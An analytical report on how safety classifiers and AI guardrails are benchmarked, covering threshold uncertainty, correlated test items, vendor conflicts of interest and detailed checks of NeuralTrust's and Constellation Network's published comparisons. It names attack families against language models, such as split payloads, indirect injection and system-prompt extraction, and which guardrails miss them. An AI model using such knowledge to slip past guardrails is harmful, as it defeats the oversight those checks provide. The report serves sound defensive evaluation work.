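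The paired test doesn't account for error in the thresholds either. If A's threshold were slightly loose and B's slightly strict, A would be right in more of the disagreements without being a better classifier. At strict false-positive rates, this can be the largest source of error. In Karne's test, Qwen3Guard missed 302 of the 344 softly worded requests at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 245 at 1% and 164 at 2%. Its detection rate rose from 12% to 52% over a range not much wider than the uncertainty of a threshold set on 1,000 items. Karne used 10,000 items, which makes that uncertainty considerably smaller.

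A bootstrap can include this uncertainty in the margin of error. The tester repeats these steps several thousand times:

1. Draw a new calibration set of the same size from the original one, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Reset both classifiers' thresholds on the new set.
3. Draw a new set of harmful test items in the same way, and use it for both classifiers.
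4. Record the difference between their detection rates.

The middle 95% of the recorded differences forms the interval. Omitting the second step makes the interval too narrow. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* keeps its calibrated thresholds fixed while it resamples, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty in the thresholds. Shire and Kim reset the threshold in each of their 1,000 divisions, and they also resample the harmful items for detection rates.

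The bootstrap becomes unreliable when only a few calibration items score above the threshold, because the resampled sets can only repeat those few scores. With 1,000 harmless items and a target of 0.1%, a single item would set the threshold in most of the resampled sets. The only real fix is to collect more harmless items.

### Why variants of one prompt are not independent

All these calculations assume that each item provides separate evidence. Translations and rewordings of one prompt don't, because a classifier that misses the English version will probably miss many of the others for the same reason.

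Suppose the 100 disagreements between A and B came from only ten prompts, each in ten languages. A alone caught every version of six prompts, and B alone caught every version of four. The counts are still 60 and 40, but the real evidence is a split of 6 to 4 among ten prompts, which has a p-value of about 0.75. Usually the versions are less alike than that. If each of 100 prompts has ten versions and the results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 items carry about as much information as 182 independent ones:

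effective number = number of items / (1 + (versions per prompt − 1) × correlation)

The remedy is to treat each original prompt and all its versions as one unit, so that a bootstrap draws them together. Karne wrote each harmful request in three degrees of bluntness and resampled the requests, keeping the three versions together. Ovalle and colleagues grouped turns from the same conversation in their cross-validation.

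Treating related replies as independent can make a confidence interval much narrower. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tests a classifier that flags an email agent's reply when it overlaps heavily with the records the agent retrieved. At the default threshold, the classifier flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies from one language model, or 36%. Treating those replies as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 43%. But they came from only 24 request templates, and resampling by template gives an interval of 22% to 52%. Some of the extra width arises because the resampling also varies the mix of tasks.

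Dependence can undermine the calibration set too. In the same experiment, the classifier's calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. If those replies were independent, the rule of three would put the true false-positive rate below 1.6%. On 192 replies to new templates, the threshold flagged 15 from one language model (7.8%) and 69 from another (36%). An earlier run, in which the calibration and test replies shared templates, produced no false alarms. The new replies also drew on records in a different format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the templates from that of the format. Either way, 192 replies from 24 templates were much weaker evidence than 192 independent replies would have been.

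The minimum sample sizes also depend on this condition, because Tong and colleagues' guarantee requires independent items from the same population as future traffic. A vendor that generates 3,000 harmless prompts by filling in 50 templates has more than the 2,995 items needed for a 0.1% target, but prompts from the same template aren't independent.

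## Who ran the test and what they must disclose

A vendor that runs a test can favor its own product even if its statistics are correct and every number it reports is true. It can do so when it chooses the items, writes the policy behind the labels, configures each product, decides which versions to run and selects the results to publish.

Selective reporting can make a classifier look better than an equally good rival. Suppose a vendor compares the two on ten independent test sets, and each is equally likely to win on any one set. The vendor's classifier has about a 95% chance of winning on at least three. If the vendor publishes only three wins, readers will see a product that beats its rival every time.

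An outside tester has less reason to do this but may still not match false-positive rates. Several of the more independent tests compare classifiers at their default settings, while Reflection matched false-positive rates in a test of its own product. Buyers need to check both who ran a test and how the tester set the thresholds.

### Vendors that write their own tests

When a vendor writes both the test items and the policy, its classifier has an advantage, because the same company decided what the classifier should flag. Reflection's test has this weakness, although Reflection published results that narrow its lead.

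White Circle, which sells classifiers, built *CircleGuardBench* and released its leaderboard alongside two of the company's own models. White Circle announced that these models outperform ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key measures. The benchmark covers 17 categories of harm that White Circle defined, including crime-themed creative writing, cheating at school, and instructions for buying alcohol or tobacco.

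Some of those rivals were built for narrower tasks. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Meta's PromptGuard detects prompt injection. White Circle's policy comparison also lists no prompt-injection category for OpenAI's service, although manipulating AI systems is one of the benchmark's 17 categories. Part of White Circle's lead could therefore come from the choice of categories.

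White Circle labeled responses with three language models (Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) and dropped every response on which the models disagreed. This probably removed many labeling mistakes, but also many borderline cases.

White Circle's headline score multiplies several F1 scores together, then lowers the result for moderation errors and slow speed. A perfect classifier at the slowest acceptable speed scores 0.70, so the fastest classifier would beat it with F1 scores that multiply to 0.71. White Circle argues that teams can't use a very slow classifier in production, which is a reasonable argument for live chat. But a vendor that designs the score can set the speed penalty knowing how fast its own product runs. A buyer screening for weapons requests would do better to look at detection, false alarms and speed separately.

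### Vendors that use public test sets

Public test sets limit a vendor's choice of items but not its other choices about the test. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their company's DKnownAI Guard against products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. They drew 1,018 items from eight public datasets of attacks and harmful requests.

| Product | Harmful items caught (of 852) | Harmless items flagged (of 166) |
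|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

On these figures, DKnownAI Guard is better than every rival on both measures, so unmatched thresholds don't explain its lead.

The labels are a bigger problem. All 1,018 items were labeled malicious or harmful in the original datasets, but the vendor's reviewers decided that 166 of them were harmless. If the reviewers shared the vendor's view of what its product should block, their labels would tend to match the product's decisions. Li and colleagues don't report how many people labeled each item, how often they agreed, or whether they had seen any product's output.

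The top two products, DKnownAI Guard and Lakera Guard, made 46 and 61 errors respectively. When they disagree about an item, changing its label removes an error from one and adds one to the other. Changing eight such labels, less than 1% of the items, could therefore put Lakera ahead on total errors.

AWS handled disputed labels differently in a benchmark for tools that find security flaws in code. It moves each disputed sample to an unscored pool instead of relabeling it, so a bad challenge can remove a sample but can't add a wrong label. AWS also had people review 100 randomly chosen samples from the scored set. They found no label errors, but by the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Removing disputed samples also makes a test easier if reviewers disagree mostly about hard cases.

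Li and colleagues also had to turn each product's output into a decision to block or allow. For Azure, they counted any severity above zero as a block, although Microsoft's filters block only medium severity and above by default. This low cutoff may partly explain why Azure had the highest false-positive rate in the table, but a higher cutoff would probably have lowered its detection rate too. For Lakera, they counted only high-confidence detections. The paper explains these rules in an appendix but doesn't give the filter strength for Amazon's product, the product versions or the test dates.

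All the harmless items came from collections of harmful ones, so most were hard to classify. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary harmless traffic would produce far fewer false alarms. The test had only 166 harmless items, so the 95% interval for DKnownAI Guard's false-positive rate runs from about 6% to 15%.

### Testers working with a vendor

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published a test of safety classifiers "in partnership with NVIDIA". The company said it conducted the analysis independently but didn't explain what NVIDIA contributed. The ranking included several NVIDIA models.

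Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. Artificial Analysis converted each answer to "safe" or "unsafe", calculated F1 on each set and averaged the three scores with equal weight. It used each model's default decision and didn't match false-positive rates.

F1 depends on how common harm is in each set, so with equal weights, false alarms on ToxicChat affect the ranking much more than false alarms on XSTest. Only about 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about 0.92 on XSTest but only 0.70 on ToxicChat. A third of the WildGuard classifier's average also comes from a test set made by its own developer.

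Artificial Analysis disclosed the prompt or template for every model, which reveals differences that can't be seen in its charts. NVIDIA's models ran with their built-in format or with instructions NVIDIA wrote. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma need a policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote a different one for each.

These policies cover different things. IBM's model was told to flag jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), but the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't list them. That policy also gives a romance scene between consenting adults as an example of safe content, while a template for one of NVIDIA's models lists "Sexual" and "Profanity" as unsafe categories. By following its instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard would lose points on a test set that labels such requests harmful, and NVIDIA's model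 would lose points on one that labels them harmless.

The published material contains no evidence that Artificial Analysis wrote the policies to help NVIDIA. A fairer design would give these models one shared policy, as Reflection did, and let each vendor review its configuration before the test. Even so, readers can find these problems only because Artificial Analysis published the prompts.

A vendor can also commission a test of its own product. F5 hired the testing company SecureIQLab to run 19,679 attacks against its product AI Guardrails. According to KuppingerCole's *Beyond Benchmarks*, the product had a "composite efficacy" of 98.36%. A score based on attacks alone doesn't measure how many harmless requests the product would block, and KuppingerCole recommends that buyers require false-positive rates. Vendors also have little reason to advertise poor results, and buyers can't tell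 how many commissioned tests went unpublished.

### Outside researchers

Researchers with no product to sell have less reason to favor a vendor, but vendors can still choose how to present those researchers' findings. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets with a public leaderboard. IBM Research announced in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that the company's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places.

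IBM's claim is correct, and its models take the first four places. But IBM models make up six of the 15 entries, which partly explains the count. The leaderboard ranks models by F1 and doesn't give false-positive rates, so some of the differences in score may come from different operating points. In October 2025, its sections on detailed results and reproducibility still read "Coming soon".

The ranking also depends on how GuardBench weights languages. Its average covers six sets, two in English and one each in German, French, Italian and Spanish. MD-Judge, an open classifier, ranks 11th overall but would rank fifth on the two English sets alone, because it does much worse in the other languages. A company that serves only English speakers could therefore overlook a good candidate, though IBM's largest models would still come first.

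IBM said that its models did well on benchmarks it hadn't tested them on. The models may still have been trained on that data, since most of GuardBench's datasets already existed and its paper came out before IBM released Granite Guardian. An overlap check would make the result more convincing.

Researchers can test only the products they can access. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, searched for tools that filter the inputs and outputs of language models. They found 13, nine of them proprietary, and asked the proprietary vendors for trial or limited access. Their results cover all four open-source tools but only three of the proprietary ones, a gap they attribute to a lack of vendor participation. Lakera gave them free access.

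The missing products can make the market look better than it is. A vendor that expects to do well has more reason to cooperate, so the products researchers can test may be better than the rest. Palit and Woods suggest that testing the whole market would take a larger budget or a partner with enough influence to get vendors to take part, such as MITRE, a nonprofit that runs evaluations of security products.

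Some software licenses forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests displeased Oracle in the 1980s. Terms differ between services and can change, so testers should save the terms in force on the test date and report any that kept them from including a product or result.

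Comparing Palit and Woods' results with DKnownAI's shows why versions and dates matter. Both teams tested Lakera Guard, with very different results.

| Test items | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods' 500 prompts | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| The same prompts with the application's instructions added | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Public prompts from the company Deepset | 70.7% | 0.7% |
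| DKnownAI's 1,018 items | 95.3% | 12.7% |

Lakera may have improved its product between the two studies. DKnownAI's items may also have been easier to catch, or the product may have used a looser threshold. Palit and Woods list Lakera Guard as updated daily, so even two tests a month apart may have measured different classifiers. They also suspect that many of the tools had been trained on Deepset's prompts, which would inflate the results in the third row.

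### Test laboratories and secret items

No accepted standard exists for testing these products, as both Artificial Analysis and F5's *Setting the standard* point out. Two testing companies published methods in spring 2026.

NSS Labs (2026) announced a method for testing "AI Protection Systems", its name for guardrails that run outside the main model. The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks and policy enforcement, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to tune a product to the test.

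NSS Labs tests each product on the features its vendor documents and doesn't aim to name a single winner. This avoids penalizing a product for failing at a job it wasn't meant to do. But if two products have different features, their overall results may come from different tests, and a buyer should compare only the results of the tests they share. Neither the announcement nor NSS Labs' summary of the method sets a common false-positive rate.

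The lab also works closely with companies that have an interest in the results. Keysight Technologies, which makes test equipment, is the program's lead partner. In March, NSS Labs (2026) published two papers on AI security that it developed with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. The second paper, available as F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, lists five contributors from those companies. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that one of them, Microsoft's Zachary Riffle, called the paper's guidance "vendor-agnostic".

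The paper advises buyers to ask vendors for their test methods, the limits of their coverage and their false-positive tradeoffs. This advice is sound regardless of who helped write it. The paper also urges buyers to demand independent validation, the service NSS Labs provides, before they buy.

SecureIQLab's method borrows from antivirus testing, where software makers and test labs have long argued about fairness. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) sets rules of conduct for both sides. AMTSO has updated its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), and SecureIQLab follows version 1.3. A tester that follows the standard signs a statement promising to announce the test publicly, treat all products equally, and disclose its funding, conflicts of interest and any known imbalance in the design.

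The public record of one antivirus test, AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), lists eight products by version number, the date the test began, and the date the results came out. Two vendors chose "participant" status, which gives them certain rights in return for signed commitments. The lab tested the other six products anyway. Palit and Woods could not test many proprietary guardrails this way, because they couldn't get access without the vendor's help.

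SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) applies the AMTSO standard to guardrails. The company considered 18 products, including ones from Google, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and F5, and planned to publish results on July 20, 2026. Eight of the methodology's 32 test scenarios check for false alarms, such as blocking security training material that discusses prompt injection or mistaking an order number for a password.

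Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and SecureIQLab applies any scoring change to every product. A vendor can ask to withdraw even after seeing its results, but only on limited grounds, such as the product being out of scope. SecureIQLab then lists the product as "Tested, not published", so readers know a result is missing.

These rules make the process fairer, but they don't match the products' false-positive rates, because SecureIQLab runs each product at the default settings its vendor recommends. The scoring also mixes detection with record-keeping. Blocking an attack and logging it earns 100%, blocking without logging earns 75%, and logging without blocking earns 25%. A product that blocks every attack but logs none would score 75%, while one that blocks and logs 90% of attacks and misses the rest would score 90%. A buyer worried about a single catastrophic miss would prefer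 the first product if it didn't block too many harmless requests.

SecureIQLab says it funds the test independently, but it also sells vendors the right to use the results in marketing. Vendors with good results are more likely to pay, so the lab has some incentive to design tests on which many products do well. The lab also said it knew of no conflicts of interest in selecting vendors. F5 was on its list, and later that month F5 was advertising the results of a test it had engaged the lab to run. A report on the full comparison should mention that test, even if it did not affect the scores.

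Face recognition testing offers a model for comparing classifiers independently at matched false-positive rates. Developers submit their software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it on photographs the developers haven't seen. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same false-match rate, such as one in a million comparisons between different people. It then reports how often each algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be the miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

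Guardrails would be harder to test this way. A lab would need many thousands of harmless items to compare products at a false-positive rate such as 0.05%, and vendors would have to provide scores or enough settings for the lab to match that rate. Hosted services are also difficult to test because the vendor's servers receive every test item. Palit and Woods raise the possibility that vendors train on what users submit, in which case a test would stay secret for only one round. A lab could use ordinary customer accounts and write new items for each round, or it could require vendors to supply software to run on its own machines, as NIST does.

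### What a published comparison should disclose

A reader should be able to find the following in any published comparison, whoever ran it:

- Who paid for the test, what each partner contributed, and what other work the tester has done for the vendors.
- The version of every product and the dates on which the tester ran it. For a hosted service with no public version number, the dates matter even more.
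- Every setting, prompt and threshold, including who chose it and whether the vendor had a chance to correct it.
- Each classifier's realized false-positive rate, with the counts behind it, reported separately for ordinary and hard harmless items.
- The source of the items, the policy behind the labels, and who applied them. The tester should also report how often the labelers agreed and whether they had seen any product's output.
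- What the tester did to check for overlap with training data, what the checks found, and which vendors declined to answer questions about it.
- Every classifier's score and the correct label for each item.
- Every comparison the tester ran, including those left out of the headline results, and every product the tester tried to include but couldn't.

Item-level results are the most useful of these disclosures for an outside check because they let a reader redo the comparison at matched false-positive rates. If the items are secret or contain dangerous information, the tester can publish the scores with item numbers in place of the text and let an auditor read the text.

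Mozilla's any-guardrail, an open-source library for running safety classifiers, has a record format that covers part of this list. Its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, gives an example for Deepset's prompt-injection detector. The table shows that example's main fields and what a tester might enter for a matched comparison.

| Field | Mozilla's example | Possible entry for a matched comparison |
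|---|---|---|
| Dataset and revision | Deepset's prompt injections, test set | Names and versions of the harmful and harmless sets |
| Label mapping | Injection counts as positive | "Controversial" and "unsafe" count as harmful |
| Metric | F1 | Detection rate |
| Threshold policy | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Flags 1% of a named calibration set |
| Harness (the code that ran the test) | Published model card | Name and version of the tester's code |
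| Source | Published, with a link | Measured by the tester |
| Contamination | True | False, with the checks used |

The detector's F1 in this example is 0.91, but according to the contamination field, Deepset trained it on the same dataset. The software treats two scores as comparable only if they have the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness. For instance, it doesn't put an AUC in a column of F1 scores. It shows a missing result as a dash instead of a zero.

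These checks would still allow a comparison at unmatched false-positive rates. Two classifiers that both use a threshold of 0.5 have the same threshold policy, even if one flags 1% of harmless items and the other flags 20%. The example record also has no field for funding, product version, test date or realized false-positive rate. A tester could add those four fields and link each record to a file of item-level scores.

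## Checking two published vendor comparisons

NeuralTrust and Constellation Network both sell classifiers that detect attacks on AI systems. In 2026, each published a comparison that it describes as matched, with enough detail for readers to check the claim using simple arithmetic. NeuralTrust's false-positive rate is far higher than its rivals'. Constellation Network did match some rates, but it trained its product on prompts from the test datasets and took its rivals' scores from other papers.

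### NeuralTrust's 18-point lead

In July 2026, NeuralTrust reported that its jailbreak detector led AWS Bedrock Guardrails by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety by 59 "at matched false-positive rates". The company ran all three on 10,800 jailbreak attempts and 10,800 harmless prompts. The table's last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Product and setting | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless flagged | False flags |
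|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust, threshold 0.65 | 92.5% | 2.7% | about 290 |
| NeuralTrust, threshold 0.85 (main) | 92.0% | 2.3% | about 250 |
| NeuralTrust, threshold 0.95 | 91.2% | 2.1% | about 230 |
| Bedrock, low confidence or above | 74.1% | 0.0% | at most 5 |
| Bedrock, medium or above | 67.0% | 0.0% | at most 5 |
| Bedrock, high only | 44.8% | 0.0% | at most 5 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 33.0% | 0.0% | at most 5 |

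NeuralTrust reports its rivals' false-positive rates as 0.000, which after rounding could mean up to five false flags. Its 18-point and 59-point leads aren't measured at matched rates, because they compare NeuralTrust's main threshold, which produced about 250 false flags, with rival settings that produced five or fewer.

To match the two classifiers' false-positive rates, NeuralTrust would have to raise its threshold above 0.95 until it flagged at most five harmless prompts. About 230 harmless prompts score 0.95 or higher, so the new threshold would have to let nearly all of them through, along with some jailbreaks. NeuralTrust doesn't report how many, so its detection rate at that threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 91.2%. It would beat Bedrock only if the rate stayed above 74.1%. The published AUC of 0.991 doesn't show whether it would, because false-positive rates this low contribute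 almost nothing to the AUC.

The 18-point lead holds for a buyer who can accept a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Bedrock has no looser setting that would use the rest of that allowance, so NeuralTrust catches more on this test. For a buyer with a limit of 0.3%, like the service with 20 reviewers, Bedrock's low setting meets the limit on these prompts, but none of NeuralTrust's published thresholds does.

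### What the extra false alarms cost

For a buyer who could accept either false-positive rate, the break-even rule shows when NeuralTrust's extra detection is worth its extra false alarms. The last two columns show how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be for NeuralTrust to be the better choice, with the rivals' false-positive rates set to zero.

| Comparison | Extra harm caught | Extra harmless flagged | At 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
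|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, main threshold, against Bedrock | 17.9 points | 2.3 points | 13 | 128 |
| Jailbreaks, main threshold, against Azure | 59.0 points | 2.3 points | 4 | 39 |
| Toxicity, main threshold, against Bedrock | 4.0 points | 2.4 points | 59 | about 600 |
| Toxicity, strictest threshold, against Bedrock | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | about 300 | about 3,000 |

On a service with a million requests a day, 0.1% of them jailbreaks, NeuralTrust would catch 179 more jailbreaks than Bedrock. It would also raise about 23,000 false alarms, compared with fewer than 500 for Bedrock, which is about 128 extra false alarms for each extra jailbreak caught. A buyer who fears a catastrophic answer may well consider a miss worse than 128 false alarms, so NeuralTrust could still be the right purchase. A headline about matched rates obscures this tradeoff between misses and false alarms,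 which each buyer will weigh differently.

The case for NeuralTrust's toxicity detector is weaker. The company claims a lead of 4 to 6 points over Bedrock at matched rates, but those leads come from thresholds that flag 2.4% and 3.4% of harmless text. At its strictest threshold, NeuralTrust catches 88.6% of toxic items with about 160 false flags, while Bedrock catches 88.1% with at most five. NeuralTrust acknowledges that detection is "essentially level" at that threshold but doesn't mention the difference in false flags.

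### Better evidence in the smaller tables

NeuralTrust's results by language support its jailbreak claim better than the headline comparison does. On English prompts at the main threshold, its classifier caught 92% of jailbreaks with a precision of 1.00. If English makes up a ninth of the test, the classifier correctly flagged about 1,104 jailbreaks. Since its precision rounds to 1.00, it wrongly flagged at most five of the 1,200 harmless prompts. Bedrock also wrongly flagged at most five, and it caught 78% of jailbreaks. Both false-positive rates are therefore below 0.5%, and NeuralTrust leads by 14 percentage points. The same calculation for Galician gives a lead of 15 points.

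The assumption of equal shares fits the published totals. False-positive rates calculated this way average 2.4% across the nine languages, close to the 2.3% that NeuralTrust reports. The rates vary widely by language. On German, a precision of 0.95 implies that the detector flagged about 5% of harmless prompts.

The rate also varies by industry, from 0.6% for airlines to 5.7% for energy. If the five industries have equal shares of the harmless prompts, energy accounts for about half of the false flags. An energy company should use 5.7% in the break-even rule. If the gain in detection is the same, this more than doubles the required cost of a miss.

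The size of the lead also depends on the kind of attack. Bedrock nearly ties with NeuralTrust on attempts to extract the system prompt (98% against 99%) and comes within three points on instruction overrides and role-play. The gap is 30 points or more on attacks that split the payload into pieces, arrive indirectly, or use template-like fragments. Those three of the eight attack families account for nearly three quarters of the 18-point lead. A buyer who rarely sees such attacks would gain much less from switching.

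NeuralTrust chose those families, wrote the industry scenarios, and based the whole suite on its own definitions of harm. The company acknowledges that this gives it an advantage and calls the rivals' results indicative, not a definitive ranking. It also gives the comparison date, the Bedrock service tier and the cloud regions, and identifies its own weakest results.

NeuralTrust's result for at least one rival, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, resembles an outside measurement. Palit and Woods found that Azure Prompt Shield caught 38.9% of the malicious prompts in Deepset's collection and flagged none of the 399 harmless ones. The low detection rate and very few false alarms therefore seem to come from Microsoft's product, and not just from NeuralTrust's test suite.

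### NeuralTrust's later test on public prompts

NeuralTrust has since compared the same companies' products on public datasets. El Qadi (2025), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Detection*, a company article updated in October 2026, gives these results at default settings:

| Product | JailbreakBench attacks caught | HarmBench items caught | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 94.9% | 63.7% | 19.6% |
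| Google Model Armor | 92.0% | 67.8% | 11.6% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 82.8% | 54.0% | 26.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 78.4% | 35.5% | 28.0% |

NeuralTrust does better than Amazon and Microsoft in every column, so different thresholds don't explain its lead over them. Its lead over Microsoft is 16.5 points on JailbreakBench attacks, far below the 59 points in July, and 30 points on a second JailbreakBench set made up of harmful requests.

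Google's product, which the July comparison left out, catches more HarmBench prompts than NeuralTrust's and flags fewer of the safe prompts. El Qadi reports this openly and recommends Google's product to buyers who care most about detecting broad harmful content or avoiding false alarms.

Bedrock and Azure flagged more than a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts but almost none of the 10,800 harmless prompts in July. The settings may have differed, but the July prompts were evidently much easier to recognize as harmless than XSTest's. July's false-positive rates therefore can't be used to estimate the rates for a service whose users write about sensitive subjects.

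For the October figures, El Qadi lists 100 prompts in the JailbreakBench attack set, but scores of 94.9%, 82.8% and 78.4% don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts. They may be averages over several groups, or the listed count may be wrong. El Qadi also says that NeuralTrust tested every product in the same week, but elsewhere in the article dates the Amazon and Microsoft versions to July and the other two to October.

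El Qadi also converts the 12-point lead over Amazon into 1.2 million undetected attacks a month for a company that handles 10 million prompts. That figure would be correct only if every prompt were an attack. If 0.1% were, the difference would be about 1,200 attacks a month.

### Gate AI's seven comparisons with Lakera

Constellation Network took more care over matching. Goehausen and Sousa tested its prompt-injection and jailbreak detector, Gate AI, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. They chose one threshold for all 16 datasets instead of tuning it for each. At that threshold, Gate AI caught 95.4% of attacks and flagged 1.0% of harmless prompts.

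They also publish bootstrap intervals and don't claim a win when a rival's score falls inside Gate AI's interval. They list what the tests don't cover, including attackers who study the detector before writing a prompt, attacks hidden in stored memory, and legal or clinical language. They warn that the deployed model was trained on extra data and may perform differently from the one they tested.

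The headline F1 of 97.4% is less informative than these two rates, because about 73% of the prompts are attacks. Goehausen and Sousa calculate that a program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 84.4% on this collection.

Lakera Guard, the rival with results on the most datasets, has its own column of seven comparisons. In these, Gate AI's threshold is meant to give the same false-positive rate that Lakera published. The first five scores in the table are F1 scores, and the last two are the share of harmless prompts let through.

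| Dataset | Gate AI score | Lakera score | Gate AI false-positive rate | Lakera false-positive rate | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 88.7% | 82.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | Yes |
| ILION-Bench | 83.9% | 80.9% | 29.5% | 29.5% | Yes |
| GenTel, goal hijacking | 99.5% | 69.3% | 1.0% | about 7.4% | No |
| GenTel, jailbreaking | 98.5% | 86.8% | 1.0% | about 7.4% | No |
| GenTel, prompt leaking | 99.5% | 96.2% | 1.0% | about 7.3% | No |
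| NotInject | 97.3% | 87.6% | 2.7% | 12.4% | No |
| WildGuard, harmless | 98.6% | 82.6% | 1.4% | 17.4% | No |

Only two of the seven rows are true matches. Goehausen and Sousa mark the other five with symbols explained in a note. They report that Gate AI is at or above Lakera on every unmarked row, which covers two datasets.

On the GenTel rows, the Gate AI comparison treated Lakera's false-positive rate as unknown and set Gate AI's to 1%. But Lakera's rate can be calculated, because *GenTel-Safe* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports its accuracy, precision and detection rate. On jailbreaking, Lakera caught 82.14% of attacks with a precision of 92.12%. For every 1,000 attacks, that is 821 correct flags and about 70 false ones. The accuracy of 87.20% then implies that slightly more than half the items were attacks, so the false-positive rate was about 7.4%.

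This mismatch puts Gate AI at a disadvantage because it flagged far fewer harmless prompts than Lakera, yet it still scored higher. Gate AI also raised fewer false flags on NotInject and the WildGuard set, but those sets contain no attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would score 100% on both, so they can't show which product catches more attacks.

### The two true matches

On Deepset's prompts, Lakera's false-positive rate of 0.7% is about three false flags among 399 harmless prompts. At that same rate, Gate AI's F1 of 88.7% implies it caught about 212 of the 263 attacks (81%), compared with 186 (71%) for Lakera. Gate AI's lead in detection is therefore about 10 points, larger than its 6.4-point lead in F1.

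But Gate AI's threshold depends on three falsely flagged harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1.2%, or about five false flags, its reported F1 rises to 91.7%, which corresponds to about 227 attacks caught. Two more false flags therefore raise detection by almost six points, so false-positive rates can be matched only approximately on 399 harmless prompts.

The other match is at a false-positive rate of 29.5%, which is too high for anyone to run a filter on live traffic. *ILION* (Chitan, 2026) introduced the benchmark, ILION-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent's proposed action falls within the agent's authority. Chitan also built a competing product, and describes a "fundamental task mismatch" between this task and text moderation. A high false-positive rate for Lakera on such items is weak evidence of how often it would block ordinary prompts.

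Gate AI's 3-point lead over Lakera on ILION-Bench is also less certain than it appears. Goehausen and Sousa give an interval of 0.837 to 0.854 for Gate AI's F1, which excludes Lakera's 0.809. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing 380 items, the size of Lakera's test, from their own 400. The interval is about as narrow as one would expect if each draw left out only 20 items. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 400 items with replacement, would give an interval of roughly three points on either side of the score. Lakera's score has a similar margin of error, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

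### Gate AI had trained on the same datasets

Goehausen and Sousa used five-fold cross-validation, so Gate AI never trained on the rows it was scored on. However, it trained on the other four fifths of the collection, including thousands of prompts from the same sources. A rival that had never trained on a dataset would be at a disadvantage on it. Some rivals probably did train on these public datasets, and Goehausen and Sousa mark vendors' self-reported scores as upper bounds.

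Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) also reports a fairer test, which trained the final stage of Gate AI on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The overall F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6%, so the shortfall from a perfect score roughly doubled. The seven comparisons with Lakera use the higher, cross-validated scores.

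Goehausen and Sousa used published scores for Lakera and the other rivals instead of running them, and some of those scores were measured on different samples of the same dataset. The Deepset scores come from Palit and Woods, who were searching for products in August 2024, nearly two years before the Gate AI report, so Lakera's current version may be better. The other six come from papers that introduced competing detectors, so their authors may have had less reason to configure Lakera well.

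The thresholds are a smaller concern. For each matched comparison, Goehausen and Sousa set the threshold on the same prompts they then scored, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the result. They describe the global threshold inconsistently, writing in one passage that they searched for it using predictions on the scored prompts and in another that it came from separate validation data. Tuning a single threshold on 12,111 scored prompts can't inflate the result much, but tuning one on a small dataset can.

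### Matched results that the table leaves out

Gate AI's comparison with rivals other than Lakera has a more serious flaw. The main line for each dataset compares Gate AI at its global threshold with the best rival. Some datasets also have a second line, with Gate AI's threshold adjusted to match a rival's false-positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa choose that rival by going down the ranking until they find one whose published rate would raise Gate AI's score. If every available rate would lower the score, they drop the line.

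This rule keeps the favorable matches and discards the unfavorable ones. Three datasets have a second line:

| Dataset | Gate AI at global threshold, against best rival | Gate AI after resetting |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 80.2% against 88.0% | 91.9%, at a 0.0% rate |
| ILION-Bench | 74.6% against 85.2% | 83.6%, at a 7.9% rate |
| Deepset | 90.8% against 88.0% | 91.7%, at a 1.2% rate |

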